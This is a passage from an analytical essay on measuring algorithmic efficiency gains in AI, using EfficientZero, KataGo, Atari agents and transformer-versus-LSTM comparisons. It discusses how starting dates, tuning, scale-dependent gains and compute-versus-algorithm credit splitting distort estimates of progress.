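No comparable rate exists for compute. EfficientZero ran about 18 billion playouts, while DQN probably used the equivalent of about 1.25 billion network evaluations. Even if EfficientZero did no computation besides the playouts, it would have used less than DQN only if each playout took less than about a fourteenth of the arithmetic of one pass through DQN's network.

Chip time fell from about 228 hours for DQN (if its 9.5 days were on one chip) to 28 GPU-hours. That is a factor of eight in 81 months, or a halving every 27 months. But hardware that doubled in speed every two years would have become about ten times faster over the same period, so faster chips could account for the whole reduction.

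It is fair to record EfficientZero as a 500-fold reduction in samples with no demonstrated saving in compute. The sample reduction may be very valuable for a robot, but it has almost no value for an emulator that runs thousands of frames a second.

### KataGo and the choice of a starting date

KataGo's paper appeared in February 2019, 14 months after AlphaZero's preprint. A 50-fold gain over that period is 5.6 doublings, or one every 2.5 months. If that rate had continued for seven years, training a program as strong as ELF would have taken a few milliseconds on one GPU by early 2026.

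But Wu measured the factor of 50 against ELF, whose paper came out in the same month as KataGo's, so the formula gives no meaningful doubling time. Even a one-month gap would have given a doubling every five days.

One could argue for using AlphaZero's date, because ELF replicated AlphaZero and its run shows how much compute the 2017 method needed in practice. However, that compute also reflects ELF's longer searches and any inefficiency in Facebook's software. An analyst could instead take both the date and the compute from AlphaZero, which used 19 to 41 TPU-years against KataGo's 1.4 GPU-years. If a TPU did the same work as a V100, the factor would be 14 to 29, and efficiency would have doubled every three to four months. But the chips differ, and the two programs never played each other.

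The reduction in compute is much better supported than any rate of progress calculated from it. KataGo and ELF ran on the same type of GPU and played matches against each other, so the claim that KataGo used about 50 times less compute than ELF's run rests on a real comparison. But a single comparison by one developer at one time cannot show how fast the field was progressing.

### Tuning and extra compute

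A measured gain in sample efficiency may come from a new method, better settings for an old one, or more computation per sample. According to Dorner, retuned versions of Rainbow were more than ten times as sample-efficient as the original on small budgets, but used up to 32 times as much compute per sample. In a trend based on sample counts, this gain looks the same as three or four doublings of algorithmic progress.

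If a tenfold gain of this kind were part of EfficientZero's factor of 500, a factor of 50 would remain, and the doubling time would rise from nine months to 14. This calculation is only illustrative, because Rainbow's gain was at scores far below DQN's and may not hold at higher scores.

Better settings can count as progress if a team publishes them and they work on other tasks, since later teams then save samples or compute. Dorner doubts that settings often carry over to other tasks, and expects tuning to bring diminishing returns. Either way, a new method should get credit only for its improvement over a well-tuned old one.

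Extra compute cannot explain all the progress he measured. He found that most improvements needed far less than 32 times as much compute per sample, and that the DQN variants in his Atari trend all used networks of the same size. A trend that included BBF would be harder to interpret, because BBF uses a larger network and extra updates.

### Gains that depend on scale

A single efficiency factor assumes that a method saves the same proportion of compute at every budget. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced the factor with a function $f(C)$, where the new method needs compute $C/f(C)$ to match the old method at compute $C$.

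Suppose the reducible part of the error falls as $C^{-a}$ with the old method and as $C^{-b}$ with the new one, where $b$ is larger. Setting the two errors equal gives

$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1 - a/b}$$

If $a/b$ were 0.8, every hundredfold increase in compute would multiply the gain by 2.5, so the method would look better each year simply because laboratories were using more compute.

Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network for text. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They extrapolated the pattern to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, the trend value for notable models in 2023, though the largest runs used more. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by an estimated factor of 352. A better rule for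 dividing compute between model size and training text contributed a further factor of 3.7, and all the changes whose benefit did not depend on scale together contributed only 2.6. Multiplied together, the gains came to about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes made up 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

Estimated algorithmic progress over the same period is much slower at small compute budgets. For models trained with $10^{16}$ operations, the estimated improvement from algorithms is perhaps 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give for hardware.

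The measured rate of progress also depends on the reference method. In a series of ever larger transformers that use *mixture of experts*, a design that runs only part of the network for each token, efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. The same models are always about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the growth rate relative to that reference is zero.

The evidence is not conclusive. The transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained had at most 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated from much smaller models. Better settings for LSTMs might also narrow the gap between them and transformers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted a model to historical results and found changes in the exponents negligible. But newer methods and more compute arrive together in historical data, so their effects are hard to separate with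 such a fit.

Some efficiency gains in self-play and Atari agents seem to grow with scale, while others seem to shrink. Three of KataGo's techniques helped more as training went on, so a short test would understate their benefit. Ye and colleagues consider EfficientZero's off-policy correction unnecessary when data is plentiful, so a gain measured at 100,000 steps could overstate the gain at 50 million.

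Gains measured one at a time also may not multiply when the changes are combined. Gundlach and colleagues tested changes to language models separately and found gains whose product was 21.7, but the same changes together gave a gain of only 7.9. Wu did not run such a combined test for KataGo, so its product of 9.1 could be too high or too low.

### Splitting progress between compute and algorithms

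The usual way to divide the credit is to treat algorithms as whatever compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes this as

$$\text{capability} = A \times T$$

where $T$ is training compute and $A$ is the quality of the algorithms. Economists estimate productivity in a similar way, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not account for. Hernandez and Brown used the same reasoning when they multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in compute for the largest experiments from 2012 to 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, to get a 7.5-million-fold growth in "effective compute". On a logarithmic scale, algorithms made up about a fifth of that total.

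The multiplication works only if the efficiency gain is the same at every budget. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains how the gain can vary, using a line that relates capability to the logarithm of compute. Every budget gains equally if better algorithms only raise the line, but if they make it steeper, large budgets gain more, and the contributions of algorithms and compute can no longer be cleanly separated.

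Suppose a laboratory adopts a new method while its budget grows 100-fold. At the old budget, the new method is as good as ten times the compute with the old one, and at the new budget it is as good as 40 times. The laboratory's results now match what the old method would have achieved with 4,000 times the original budget. There are two ways to divide this total:

| Change made first | Credit to the method | Credit to compute | Method's share (logarithmic) |
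|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 10 | 400 | 28% |
| Compute | 40 | 100 | 44% |

An analyst can count the change in algorithm or the change in budget first. Part of the gain exists only because the laboratory changed both, so the analyst should give the range or say which budget the factor refers to.

This also affects forecasts of what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that a leap in algorithms would not bring arbitrarily large advances until laboratories had the compute to exploit it. The paper calls the evidence against the simple product conclusive, but the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues cannot support so strong a claim.

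In reinforcement learning, extra samples make it even harder to separate gains due to algorithms from gains due to compute. Dorner found that the best median score on Atari doubled every 12 months when researchers could use any number of frames, and every 23 months when they were limited to 200 million per game. He concludes that roughly half of the progress came from using more samples. The other half came from better algorithms and more compute per sample, which his data cannot separate.

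KataGo's later history has the same ambiguity. It passed ELF after 513 GPU-days, while networks from 2022 had been trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The later networks used 29 times as much compute and also benefited from the original gain and several later changes to the program. The factor of 50 was measured at ELF's strength, so multiplying it by 29 to get 1,450 times ELF's effective compute is valid only if that factor also held for much stronger play.

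A factor measured in one game may not apply to another. Braun notes that the same compute may need to be divided differently for finishing more long games of Go than for searching more chess positions. KataGo's entry in a record of algorithmic progress should therefore specify Go, self-play compute and ELF's playing strength, and list the saving in moves as part of the factor of 50. EfficientZero's entry belongs in a column for samples. Its compute column should stay blank until someone trains EfficientZero and DQN to the same score and counts the operations.
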